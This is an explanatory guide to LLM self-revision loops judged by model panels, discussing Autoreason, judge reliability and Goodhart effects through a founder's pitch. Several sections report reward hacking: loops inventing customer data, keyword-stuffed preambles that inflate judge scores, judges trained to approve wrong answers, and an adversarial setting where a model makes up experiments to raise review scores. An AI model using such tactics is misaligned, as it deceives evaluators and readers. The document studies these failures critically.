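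Suppose the two investors agree on 30 of the 40 pairs, or 75%. The panel always picks a winner and matches them on 24 of those 30. On the other ten pairs, it agrees with exactly one investor. Its average agreement with an investor is therefore (24 + 24 + 10) / 2 = 29 pairs, or 72.5%, close to the investors' 75% agreement with each other. If the panel calls ties, the founder should count them separately, because a tie in the loop keeps the incumbent version.

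The 80% figure for undisputed pairs would have looked better than the investors' own 75%, but it excludes the hard cases. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) recommends comparing judges and people on the same items and splitting the results by how much the people agree. For every criterion in its three benchmarks, people reached only partial or low consensus on more than a third of the items.

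With forty pairs, the margin of error on 72.5% is about 14 percentage points either way. The result is precise enough to rule out coin-flipping but not to choose between two good panels.

The founder should also try some crude rules on the same pairs, such as "the newer version wins" and "the longer version wins". Suppose an investor prefers the newer pitch in 70% of pairs. A judge that always picks the newer one then agrees with that investor 70% of the time without reading a word. Kappa exposes this:

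```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
      = (0.70 - 0.70) / (1 - 0.70) = 0
```

If the two investors barely agree with each other, the panel has no shared judgment to match. The founder then has to decide whose taste she is writing for, or use the panel only to discard versions with definite faults. *CreativityPrism* (2025) removed two types of question from one of its tests, including story-writing questions, after feedback from annotators, because the answers were very subjective to judge.

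If the panel does about as well as the investors and clearly better than the crude rules, she can let it choose between pitches of this kind. She needs fresh labels whenever she changes the judges, the rubric or the type of text. She also needs them after many rounds, because the loop can start to produce pitches that score higher with the judges without being better.

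## Running the whole loop with the option to change nothing

The founder now has a critic, an author, a way of merging versions and a panel of judges. *Autoreason* (SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT, 2026), published by the AI company Nous Research, combines the same parts into one loop. It adapts autoresearch by replacing the measured score with a panel's vote. In every round, the panel can also vote to leave the draft unchanged.

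The loop is designed to counter three familiar faults of plain self-revision. Models invent problems (*prompt bias*), their output grows with each revision (*scope creep*), and they almost never decline to make changes, even when told to be conservative (*lack of restraint*).

A loop should be able to leave a draft unchanged because most changes to a decent draft may make it worse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own task instructions and tested every rewrite on 600 questions with known answers. On one task, between 75% and 100% of the first rewrites improved on the original one-sentence instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the version they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task. A pitch differs from an instruction for sorting questions, and nobody can measure its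 quality this way. But if the odds are at all similar, a loop that always accepts the newest version will usually accept a worse one.

### One pass through autoreason

Each pass starts with the incumbent, A.

1. A critic reads A and lists its problems, without suggesting fixes.
2. An author reads the task, A and the critique, and writes a revision, B.
3. Another call reads the task, A and B, without knowing which is which, and merges them into AB.
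4. Three judges each rank A, B and AB against the original task. Every judge sees different labels and a different order.
5. A Borda count picks the winner, and A wins any tie.
6. The winner becomes the new A. The loop stops once A has won two passes in a row.

One pass takes six calls, each in a fresh session, so only the founder sees the drafting history. If the three judges rank the versions A-AB-B, AB-B-A and B-A-AB, the versions all tie at six points and A stays.

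The prompts are short. The critic has to find "real problems", such as things that won't work, needless complexity, wrong assumptions and missing pieces. It isn't given the option of reporting none, so it can still invent faults, and asking about missing pieces encourages the author to add material. The safeguard against both is that the judges can later keep A.

The author's instructions are to make only changes that address valid criticisms and to note which problem each change fixes. These notes reveal which version is the revision, so anyone copying the method should remove them before passing the text to the judges. The merging instructions are to take the strongest elements of each version, and they include the sentence "This is not a compromise." The team experiments described earlier suggest that such an instruction has only a weak effect.

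In a later version of the judges' prompt, each judge first assesses what every text gets right and wrong, whether its numbers are defensible and whether it has too much detail. With this change, the loop stopped after 5 passes instead of 14 or 15 on one task, and after 8 instead of 12 on another. That saves money, but SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT did not report whether the texts were better.

### What two wins in a row can show

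It is tempting to read two straight wins as proof that the draft is finished. But A would also win some passes if the judges ranked the versions at random. Three judges can produce 216 combinations of rankings, and A wins 86 of them, or 40%, because ties go to A. The average wait for two wins in a row is then:

```
expected passes = (1 + p) / p²
                = (1 + 0.398) / 0.398² ≈ 8.8
```

A loop with random judges would therefore stop after about nine passes on average, and 96% of such loops would stop within 25. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT report a set of 15 runs with Claude Sonnet 4 that all stopped, after 7.3 passes on average. They treat this as evidence that the method converges reliably, but judges who couldn't tell the versions apart would have produced a similar result.

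The judges in the main experiment leaned towards change, though, rather than choosing at random. Over 91 passes on five tasks, AB won 37, B won 30 and A, the unchanged draft, won 24, or 26%. A won less often than chance would predict, even though ties went in its favour.

*AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews and revises proposals for telescope time, stops only when two successive drafts are nearly the same (a cosine similarity above 0.90) and the reviewer's score has stopped changing. That rule wouldn't end a loop whose author keeps rewriting heavily, but Autoreason's rule can, because it depends on which version wins and not on how much the new versions differ.

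### Results on five open tasks

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 filled every role. It worked on a go-to-market strategy, a notification system design, a remote work policy, competitive positioning and an incident response plan. Four simpler loops started from the same drafts and ran for 15 passes each, with no judges. In the first, the model was to make minimal improvements. In the second, its only instruction was "Improve this document". In the third, it was to act as a demanding reviewer and rewrite the text, and in the fourth, it was to critique the text and then revise it in a separate step.

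A new panel of seven Sonnet 4 judges then ranked the five final texts for each task. A text that all seven put first scores 35, one that all seven put last scores 7, and the average is 21.

| Loop | Average | Strategy | Design | Policy | Positioning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoreason | 27.8 | 35 | 19 | 29 | 25 | 31 |
| Critique and revise | 22.4 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 32 | 19 |
| Demanding reviewer | 22.0 | 18 | 19 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
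| Minimal improvements | 17.6 | 21 | 19 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| "Improve this" | 12.2 | 18 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 14 |

Autoreason came first on three tasks and second on the other two, once in a three-way tie. The design scores add up to 90 instead of 105, so one of the seven rankings is probably missing.

The same model wrote the texts, guided the revisions and scored the results, which can bias the scores. Maryanskyy and colleagues found that the advantage of choosing over blending fell by about half when independent judges did the grading. The bias is likely to be worse here, because Sonnet 4 had selected autoreason's final texts in 10 to 28 votes before scoring them, and had not voted on the other loops' texts. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT prepared blinded texts for human raters but have reported no human ratings.

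These judges also seem to favor substantial rewriting. After one pass of each method, the demanding reviewer averaged 29.0, autoreason 22.2 and the minimal edit 7.6, barely above the lowest possible score. The minimal edits may really have been the worst, but judges that reward elaboration would produce the same ranking.

To test whether length explained the results, SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT cut the strategy texts to 1,465 words and had seven judges compare autoreason's with each of the others. Autoreason won 7–0 against three loops and lost 6–1 to the minimal edit, which makes 22 wins out of 28, although the paper gives 21. Cutting was a poor way to equalise the texts, because the critique-and-revise text lost the last third of its 2,225 words and would have looked unfinished whatever its quality. The loss to the minimal edit is more informative, since that text was short to begin with. Once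 length no longer counted, a prompt asking for restraint did better on this task than an elaborate loop.

Another test gave both approaches about the same number of model calls. Autoreason had used roughly 90 on the strategy task, so the critique-and-revise loop ran for 90 passes. Seven judges ranked the result together with autoreason's text and the critique-and-revise text from pass 15, with a maximum of 21 points:

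| Text | Score | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and revise, 15 passes | 16 | 2,225 |
| Autoreason | 15 | 1,539 |
| Critique and revise, 90 passes | 11 | 2,433 |

SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT conclude that autoreason's advantage on open tasks is that extra passes don't ruin the text. That seems fair, but the first row matters more for the founder because it shows that fifteen rounds of critique and revision did at least as well at a fraction of the price. On the same task, autoreason had scored a perfect 35 and critique-and-revise only 13, so results can vary widely between panels.

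The loop can also add invented facts to a business document. The first strategy draft was a generic plan with a price of $49 per user. After 14 passes, the model had added made-up figures for customer problems and the profit on each sale, along with made-up details of how customers had validated the product. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT state that the draft became more coherent and specific, not more accurate. Judges who see only the text will reward an invented customer as readily as a real one, so the founder has to use the list of claims to check for additions as well as losses.

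### A weak author with a stronger judge

The most striking result comes from a test in which Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, wrote a pitch, a policy memo and a go-to-market strategy, with Sonnet 4 as the judge. Each task had six texts to rank, so the maximum score was 42.

| Method | Pitch | Policy | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoreason | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| First draft, unrevised | 35 | 31 | 35 |
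| Minimal improvements | 17 | 32 | 24 |
| Critique and revise | 18 | 12 | 19 |
| Demanding reviewer | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| "Improve this" | 17 | 16 | 13 |

The judges nearly always thought plain self-revision left Haiku's work worse than the first draft. The word counts make this believable. After 15 passes, the demanding reviewer had cut the pitch from 345 words to 102, and critique-and-revise had cut the policy from 331 to 137. Autoreason's pitch grew to 476 words. A vote that can reject a bad cut is clearly useful here.

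The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Going by the reported word counts, a judge that always chose the longest text would also have given autoreason full marks. The loop also had help from a better model. When Haiku did its own judging, autoreason lost to the unrevised draft on the pitch (18 to 22), tied on the policy (19 each) and won on the strategy (25 to 14). It therefore beat the unrevised draft on one of the three tasks, not two as SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT count it.

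Another comparison ranked Haiku's autoreason texts against single drafts by Sonnet 4, which had served as the judge. Sonnet's drafts averaged 29.0 out of 35 and Haiku's refined texts 22.3. Sonnet was again ranking its own work, which may have widened the gap. Still, a founder with access to a stronger model should probably have it write the pitch instead of paying for it to judge a weaker model's attempts.

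SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT argue that autoreason most helps models of middling ability, which can write varied drafts but can't choose well between them. It beat the best alternative by 8.3 points out of 42 for Haiku 3.5 and by 5.4 out of 35 for Sonnet 4, while Llama 3.1 8B did 1.3 points worse with it than with a single draft. The idea is plausible, but Haiku and Sonnet did different sets of tasks with different maximum scores, so we can't tell from these figures where the benefit peaks.

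### A strong author, with and without limits

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, the loop failed on the notification design, running for 50 passes without stopping. AB won more than 30 of the passes and A won only six. All seven judges then ranked the final text last, behind those from the four simple loops.

The judges had approved nearly every change but disliked the resulting text. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT tried adding a verifier to check whether each judge's ranking reflected real differences in quality. It usually confirmed the preference for AB, and A won only one pass in 15. They also required a new version to lead by at least two points. That made the loop stop after 15 passes, but the final text still scored only 23 points out of 49, while three of the simple loops scored 39 to 43.

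The same model did much better on short documents with firm limits: a 500-word pitch based on eight given facts, a 600-word account of a technical failure and a 500-word policy on the use of AI. The maximum score is again 35.

| Loop | Pitch | Failure report | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoreason | 30 | 26 | 31 |
| "Improve this" | 27 | 28 | 26 |
| Minimal improvements | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| Demanding reviewer | 13 | 9 | 7 |
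| Critique and revise | 10 | 12 | 14 |

The pitch is almost exactly the founder's task. Autoreason came first on it, but only three points ahead of "Improve this". Autoreason stopped after ten passes, with six wins for AB, four for A and none for B. On the failure report, which had a fixed structure and little room for choice, the minimal edit won.

SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT attribute the reversal to scope, meaning how much room a task leaves for additions. A word limit and a closed list of facts seem likely to prevent the kind of growth that ruined the notification design. But the comparison is between one open task and three limited ones on different subjects, so other differences may have contributed.

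The limits also held less well than the account suggests. Critique-and-revise produced a 932-word pitch and Autoreason's winning pitch had 632 words, both over the 500-word limit. In five repeats of the policy task, no run stopped within 25 passes, and the final texts ranged from 481 to 853 words. A limit in the prompt is evidently not enough, so the founder needs a script that discards any version over 500 words before the judges see it.

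### How approved changes can add up to a worse text

The failure on the notification design probably happened because the acceptance rule requires each new version to beat only the current one. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) analysed such rules for loops with measured scores. Suppose a rule accepts any change that raises the average score, provided no single quality drops by more than 0.05 from the current version. Ten accepted changes can then lower one quality by 0.5.

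Circular verdicts can also keep a loop from getting anywhere. Hamm and Zhang give an example with three versions and three criteria, which could be clarity, evidence and tone:

| Version | Clarity | Evidence | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If version 2 beats version 1 on two of three criteria, version 3 beats version 2 in the same way, and version 1 beats version 3, a majority rule would accept every change and return to version 1 with no gain in the average. In autoreason's main experiment, only one pass in 91 had a circular result. But that count only compares the three versions within a pass, so it doesn't rule out a circle that takes ten passes to complete.

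The remedy is to compare new versions with a fixed reference as well. Hamm and Zhang had a small model, Qwen3-4B, improve a prompt for six kinds of task that a program could mark. When the rule used only the average score, at least one kind of task fell more than 0.2 below its starting score at some point in 13 of 30 runs. When the rule also compared each kind's score with its starting score, or with its best score so far, this happened in none of 30. However, the final average improved somewhat less with the fixed reference.

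The paper warns that its guarantees no longer hold when the scorer is a model judge with an unknown bias. The founder can still borrow the idea by keeping every version and checking the latest one against the original on each item of her brief. A clear opening and a correct revenue figure are requirements, so a livelier closing line shouldn't make up for losing either.

Requiring a new version to beat the incumbent by a margin helped in Hamm and Zhang's experiments. When runs started from a strong prompt, the average score fell noticeably in 7 of 10 runs without a margin and in none of 10 with one. But Hu and Tang tried several stricter acceptance rules and found that none reliably gave a better final result than keeping whichever version scored higher. Together with autoreason's two-point rule, these results suggest using a margin to save calls, without counting on it to produce a better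 pitch.

### Tests of the individual parts

SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT also varied the panel, the voting rule and the parts of the loop, using Sonnet 4 as the author. They mostly measured how many passes the loop took to stop.

| Version of the loop | Passes |
|---|---|
| One judge | 7 |
| Three judges | 18 |
| Seven judges | 6 |
| Three judges, Borda count | 23 |
| Three judges, first choices only | More than 25 |
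| All parts | 24 |
| No merged version | 2 |
| No revision | 3 |

From this they conclude that larger panels decide faster, that the Borda count works better than counting first choices, and that the loop needs both B and AB. The table can't support all of these conclusions, because each figure appears to come from one run, and run lengths vary widely. When they ran the strategy task five times at the same settings, four runs stopped after 6, 8, 14 and 17 passes, and the fifth hadn't stopped after 30. Seven judges stopped the loop three times as fast as three judges, but a single judge was almost as fast as seven.

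Their explanation for the voting rule is also puzzling. They write that three judges often split their first choices three ways, which kept the incumbent from winning repeatedly. But if ties go to the incumbent, a three-way split should help it. With judges who choose at random, the incumbent would win 48% of passes if only first choices counted, compared with 40% under the Borda count.

Removing a part of the loop had a larger effect, but this is also hard to interpret. If judges chose at random between only two versions, A would win half the passes, and the loop would stop after two passes a quarter of the time. The loop without a merged version produced a final text of 907 words, and the full loop produced one of 1,432. No panel compared the two texts, so it isn't known which was better.

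The evidence for stopping after two straight wins, rather than one or three, comes from 17 runs. After a single win for A, a later version replaced it in 94% of the runs that continued. When the rule required three straight wins, 24% of runs never stopped, and when it required four, 47% never stopped. A panel compared the results in only one case, and it preferred the strategy from pass 15, when A had won twice in a row, to the one from pass 25 by six votes to one.

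Two wins is therefore a reasonable choice, but the reported number of passes isn't credible. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT write that all 17 runs reached two wins, after 3.9 passes on average. Five of those runs are the main tasks, which took 80 passes in total. That would put the average across all 17 runs at 4.7 even if the other 12 had taken none. Another of the 17 is the run that hadn't stopped after 30 passes. The founder should plan for more than four passes.

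### Stories that writers revise alone

Unlike Autoreason, which protects the current draft, *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) is meant to preserve variety, because writers who keep reading one another's drafts tend to become alike. Three copies of a model take on different personas, such as a humanistic or an ecological writer, and each drafts a science fiction story of about 300 words. They comment on one another's first drafts, and each then uses the comments to revise its own story without seeing the others' revisions. A revision doesn't have to beat the earlier version, and the stories are never merged.

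They compared this with four other arrangements on 100 prompts, using Llama 3.2 3B as the writer and GPT-4o as the judge. Each score is an average over five criteria, including scientific ideas and character, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One writer, one attempt | 3.54 |
| A teacher advises three students | 3.64 |
| Writers debate one another's drafts | 3.74 |
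| Writers read one another's drafts and update their own | 3.84 |
| Blind comments, private revision | 4.00 |

Private revision scored highest on every criterion, but it led open discussion by only 0.16 points. The single writer's scores varied far more from story to story than those of the leading methods, so part of the gain may come from fewer failures rather than improvements to the good stories. Scores peaked at about three rounds and three writers, and adding more writers lowered them on every criterion. The method uses about nine times the resources of a single attempt.

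Unlike *Autoreason*, the study by Li and colleagues collected human ratings. Nine students scored only the new method's stories, using the same scale as GPT-4o. Their averages were between 3.94 and 4.02, very close to GPT-4o's, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.69. The ratings therefore support GPT-4o's scores for those stories, but they can't show that readers would prefer the new method's stories to a single writer's.

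The founder could use the method to get three distinct pitches before the loop begins. Three authors could start from different angles, exchange comments once and revise alone. She would then choose one pitch as the first incumbent.

### A designer and a critic that uses the page

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a loop used at Anthropic to design web pages. One agent, the generator, writes the page. A separate evaluator opens it in a browser, clicks through it, scores it and writes a critique for the next round. Each page went through 5 to 15 rounds, which took up to four hours.

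The evaluator scored each design on coherence, originality, the technical quality of details such as spacing and contrast, and usability. Claude already did well on the last two, so Rajasekaran gave more weight to the first two and told the evaluator to penalise stock patterns, such as purple gradients over white cards. He also gave it examples he had scored, to bring its judgments closer to his.

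Some of the improvement came before any critique, because the generator was also given the criteria. Its first attempts were already better than those of a model without them. This fits the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that a better first prompt can replace a round of correction. As a side effect, the phrase "museum quality" in the criteria pushed the pages towards one particular look.

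After each critique, the generator could refine its design or abandon it for another. When asked for a Dutch art museum's website, it produced nine versions of a polished dark page. In the tenth round it discarded that design and built a 3D room with pictures on the walls and doorways to other galleries. A loop that only fixes listed faults, or merges the new version with the old, would be unlikely to change the design so completely.

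The same freedom makes it easy to lose good work. Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, and the designs tended to grow more complicated with each round. This loop didn't keep track of the best version so far, so someone has to save every version and review them at the end.

Even as a separate role, the evaluator was too lenient. In related work on software, it found real problems and then justified approving the result anyway. To correct this, Rajasekaran spent several rounds reading its logs, looking for verdicts he disagreed with and rewriting its prompt. He found this much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary on tasks the generator could already do reliably, but it still caught gaps in harder ones.

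This is one engineer's account of his own company's models, and it has no controlled comparison of the designs. It is useful because it details what went wrong, and because a person with definite taste kept checking the evaluator against that taste.

### A procedure for the founder

The steps below follow autoreason, with additions from the other work. Nobody has tested this exact combination.

| Step | Model calls |
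|---|---|
| 1. Write the brief, the word limit and a list of permitted facts | 0 |
| 2. Put all of these in the first prompt and get a draft | 1 |
| 3. Read the draft, and use it as it is if it's good enough | 0 |
| 4. Ask a fresh critic for faults, with "no change needed" as a permitted answer | 1 per pass |
| 5. Have an author fix the faults that hold up, giving B | 1 per pass |
| 6. Merge A and B under neutral labels, giving AB | 1 per pass |
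| 7. Discard versions that are too long or that add, lose or alter a fact | 0 |
| 8. Have three judges rank what remains, with ties going to A | 3 per pass |
| 9. Stop after two straight wins for A, or after ten passes | 0 |
| 10. Compare the result with the first draft and with one from the middle | 12 |
| 11. Let a reader who resembles the investor choose among those three | 0 |

Step 3 is easy to skip. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) recommends refining an answer only when its estimated quality is too low for it to be usable. In that study, experts said the answer they preferred needed no further work 42% of the time when it was the original and 52% of the time when it had been refined from a critique, a difference that could be due to chance.

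If the critic answers "no change needed", the pass can count as a win for A after a single call. The limit of ten passes is a judgement based on autoreason's runs, where the judges' ratings of successive versions levelled off between passes 5 and 10. In step 10, three judges, preferably from another developer, compare each pair in both orders.

A full-length run takes 1 + 10 × 6 + 12 = 73 calls. If A wins the first two passes, the first draft is kept and step 10 is unnecessary, so the total is 13. Even the longer run costs little for a 500-word pitch, but it may be expensive for a long report. Autoreason's open tasks typically took 60 to 150 calls.

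The log of each pass should record the winner, the judges' rankings, the word count and the faults reported. It will usually show which part is failing:

| Part | Sign of failure | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Pass 8 brings as many faults as pass 1 | Test it on a text that readers agree is sound |
| Author | B changes passages that no fault mentions | Ask for separate edits |
| Merging step | AB wins pass after pass while the text grows | Enforce the word limit, or drop AB |
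| One judge | It returns no usable ranking, or opposes whatever the others favour | Replace it |
| Panel | Its choice follows the order of the versions | Ask in both orders |
| Acceptance rule | A wins about 40% of the time | Check whether the judges can tell the versions apart |
| Stopping rule | The loop reaches its limit | Compare saved versions instead of adding passes |
| Whole loop | Readers prefer an earlier version | Go back to it |

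A faulty judge can keep a loop from finishing and make the text seem difficult. When SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT used a mixed panel to refine a draft of their own paper, the loop ran for more than 11 passes without stopping. Their program had failed to read Gemini's rankings, which left only two judges. *Autoresearch for Marketplace Catalogs* (2026) describes a loop that stalled because one critic had a veto and consistently rejected proposals that the others rated well.

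Bias towards a position is harder to spot, because it can make a judge look consistent. *Reels-RSI* (2026) describes a loop that improves a program for making explainer videos. When its developers reran the judging, the original judge chose the new version on one topic by three votes to none, three times. All of those votes went to the video presented second. Repeating the comparison had only made the verdict look more certain. The developers found the bias when they sorted the votes by position.

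## How a loop comes to please its judge

Suppose the founder's judges gave her pitch 6 out of 10 at the start and 9 after eight rounds. The pitch may be better, but the judges may also have kept versions they happened to overrate, or the author may have learned from their comments what they reward.

### Keeping the version the judge overrates

In the simplest case, an author writes n versions without seeing any comments, a judge scores them, and the founder keeps the one with the highest score. An overrated version is more likely to win than an underrated one, so the winner's score is usually too high. This is a mild form of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people use it to guide their choices. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this form seems the easiest to correct.

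If scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, and r is the correlation between them, then on average:

```
gain the judge sees = m(n)
true gain           = r · m(n)
```

Here m(n) is how far the highest of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten versions it is 1.54. With r = 0.5, the improvement is 1.54 standard deviations by the judge's scores and 0.77 for the reader.

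| Versions | Gain the judge sees | True gain, r = 0.5 | True gain, r = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.68 |

The loss looks larger in points. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 5 points across versions, and random error raises the standard deviation of the judge's scores to 10, which gives r = 0.5. The best-scoring of ten versions then scores, on average, 15.4 points above the mean but is only 3.9 points better. The real gain is r², or a quarter, of the gain in score. Hu and Tang point out that animal breeders use this equation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will reach the next generation.

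The r in the formula has to be measured across versions of the same text, which usually gives a lower figure than the one people report. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts and compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts got generally good answers.

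In the simple model, a judge captures a share r of the gain a perfect judge would achieve, so r corresponds to s in the earlier formula for choosing between drafts. The model predicts a share of 27% for GPT-5, which captured 21%. Tied scores help explain the shortfall, since GPT-5 gave two answers the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers at a time, asking which was better raised the share from 21% to 61%, although that test included some very easy pairs.

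The overstatement also builds up over many rounds, even when the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Hu and Tang's loops kept a rewritten instruction if it answered more questions correctly than the old one. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the loops used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when they used 256. When Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction that was already good, the first four 16-question loops on each of two tasks showed average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. A panel of three judges is also a small sample, so some of the founder's three-point rise is probably luck.

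This kind of luck makes a gain look bigger than it is, but doesn't turn it into a loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this fact to diagnose a problem in training. If a score is just true quality plus bell-shaped noise, average true quality has to keep rising as the score rises. In the paper's experiments, true quality eventually fell, so such noise alone can't explain the results.

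A judge may be about right most of the time but occasionally wildly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with such errors, higher scores can eventually go with lower quality. Even when score and quality have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% can be counterproductive. A founder who generates hundreds of pitches and keeps the top one is also selecting for pitches that the judge badly overrates.

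### Writing towards the judge's mistakes

The formula also assumes that the versions don't depend on the judge. In a refinement loop they do, because the author reads the judge's comments or a critique from a similar model.

Suppose a critic comments that a pitch lacks evidence of demand. A real fix needs a new fact, which the model writing the pitch doesn't have. It can still write that "customers consistently tell us they need this", and a judge that can't check the claim may raise the score, though an investor would ask which customers. The comment prompts the model to add such a sentence, which otherwise could win only if a draft happened to contain it. Each further round gives the model another chance to find wording that the judge scores highly.

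Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways of exploiting a judge's mistakes: training the model, selecting among its outputs and revising a text that guides it. Which is most dangerous depends on where the scoring mistake lies and whether the method can reach it.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case of the third kind. A program was improving another model's instructions, and the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords in that model's explanations. The program changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those words. The preamble broke no rule, and the scores rose even though it added no meaning.

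The clearest evidence that the judge itself can cause the problem comes from training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), small models were trained with a model judge's approval as the reward. One judge accepted 65% of its model's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. When the reward was instead for matching the correct answer, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's scores did not inflate in the same way. A refinement loop applies less pressure because it doesn't change the model, but the model still revises its output to gain the judge's approval.

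### The essay experiment

*In-context reward hacking* occurs when a loop raises its judge's score without raising quality, with no training involved. Pan, He and colleagues tested for it with human readers in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). They had a model edit 23 personal essays, written by people for college applications, five times each. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, served as both author and judge in separate calls. The judge commented on each version and gave it scores from 1 to 10, and the author used both to revise.

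An *offline judge* and 23 people with a background in the humanities also scored the essays from outside the loop. The offline judge was the same model with the same rubric, but it saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier discussion. Each essay got scores from three people, and no one saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the readers' and levelled off, while the readers' scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the other criteria, the readers saw no further improvement after the first edit, or saw the essays get worse.

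A sample run shows how this can happen. A student's essay about organising a school choral-speaking team ended with a joke, "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" The judge asked for deeper reflection on the broader implications. The author added two sentences after the joke, beginning "This experience shaped my understanding of leadership", which mostly repeated the lesson the student had already drawn. The score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged, but the score for detail fell from 9 to 7, so some of the change in scores was noise.

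Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge are vulnerable to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. But the offline judge was also the same model, and its scores stayed close to the readers'. Seeing the earlier discussion therefore seems to have affected the judge's scores more than being the same model did. This fits the finding by Khullar and colleagues that models rate their own work more generously inside the conversation that produced it.

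The researchers also varied how much of the discussion each role could see. When author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the readers', and more so with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other one, the gap was not statistically significant. This is hard to explain by the amount of history alone, since these pairs saw more in total than the pair limited to one round each. But with only 23 essays per setting, the study could have missed a real gap.

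The effect was smaller with GPT-4. Its scores were still too generous, but the readers' scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Both models are now old, and the difference between them suggests that a current model might do better.

### What newer loops show

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) tested seven models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Each model wrote complete data-science projects, with code and a short paper, and graded the others' work and its own. The writer revised each project twice, using the grader's scores and comments on 26 criteria. The average score the graders gave rose from 59% to 76%.

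Much of that rise had little to do with the comments. Alexander also had the writers revise twice without feedback, and then had the six models other than the writer grade the results. They gave 73% to the final projects with feedback and 65% to those without. Most of the difference came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been making up its data until the graders objected. Without Haiku as a writer, the figures were 78% and 74%. The strongest models had little to gain from feedback, and Opus 5.5 scored 94% with it and 93% without.

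In the third round, 51% of individual changes in score were meaningless because they were smaller than the differences between repeated gradings of the same project by the same model. A project could also score well despite serious faults. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well, and only one, the use of simulated data, lowered the scores substantially.

These results don't show widespread reward hacking, but they don't rule it out either. The writers knew the criteria, so they may have tailored their text to the rubric, and the outside graders were models using the same rubric. In most runs, one of the six graders had also guided the revisions.

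Pleasing the judge is only one possible reason for quality to fall. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted pictures of tables into web code, then scored and revised its own work seven times. A fixed formula scored each version against the correct table. Its average fell from 0.792 to 0.772 out of 1 on 476 financial tables and hardly changed on 272 tables from other documents.

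Kim then removed the judge's comments and asked only for improvements. The average loss was the same on the 99 tables that allowed a comparison, so rewriting did the damage even without the comments. In a further comparison without comments, an instruction to preserve the table's structure cut severe losses on the financial tables from 3.6% to 0.8%.

Using the judge's scores to choose among the eight versions didn't help either. Always choosing the best version would have raised the financial tables' average by 0.019, but choosing by the judge's score lowered it by 0.006 to 0.018, depending on how Kim broke ties, so keeping the first version was better. The founder has more room for real improvement because a pitch, unlike a table, has no correct answer, but she also has no formula to reveal the losses.

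### Ten rounds of editing for an automated reviewer

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, tried to raise the review scores of 984 research papers by editing them. The papers were submissions to a reviewing system for language-technology conferences, and about a third had been rejected. In each of ten rounds, Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper, chose one type of edit from a list and rewrote a passage accordingly. Another call to the same model checked that the edit type was permitted and that the original passage was in the paper.

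The researchers used three sets of instructions. The *constrained* version allowed only superficial edits, such as correcting grammar, clarifying a statement or moving material around. The *default* version listed the same edits but didn't explicitly forbid deeper changes. The *adversarial* version also allowed the model to invent experiments, improve the reported results and make up evidence. As a control, the researchers had the model review the unedited papers ten times.

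| After ten rounds | Score fell | Same score | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Default | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Adversarial | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Constrained | 22% | 42% | 36% |

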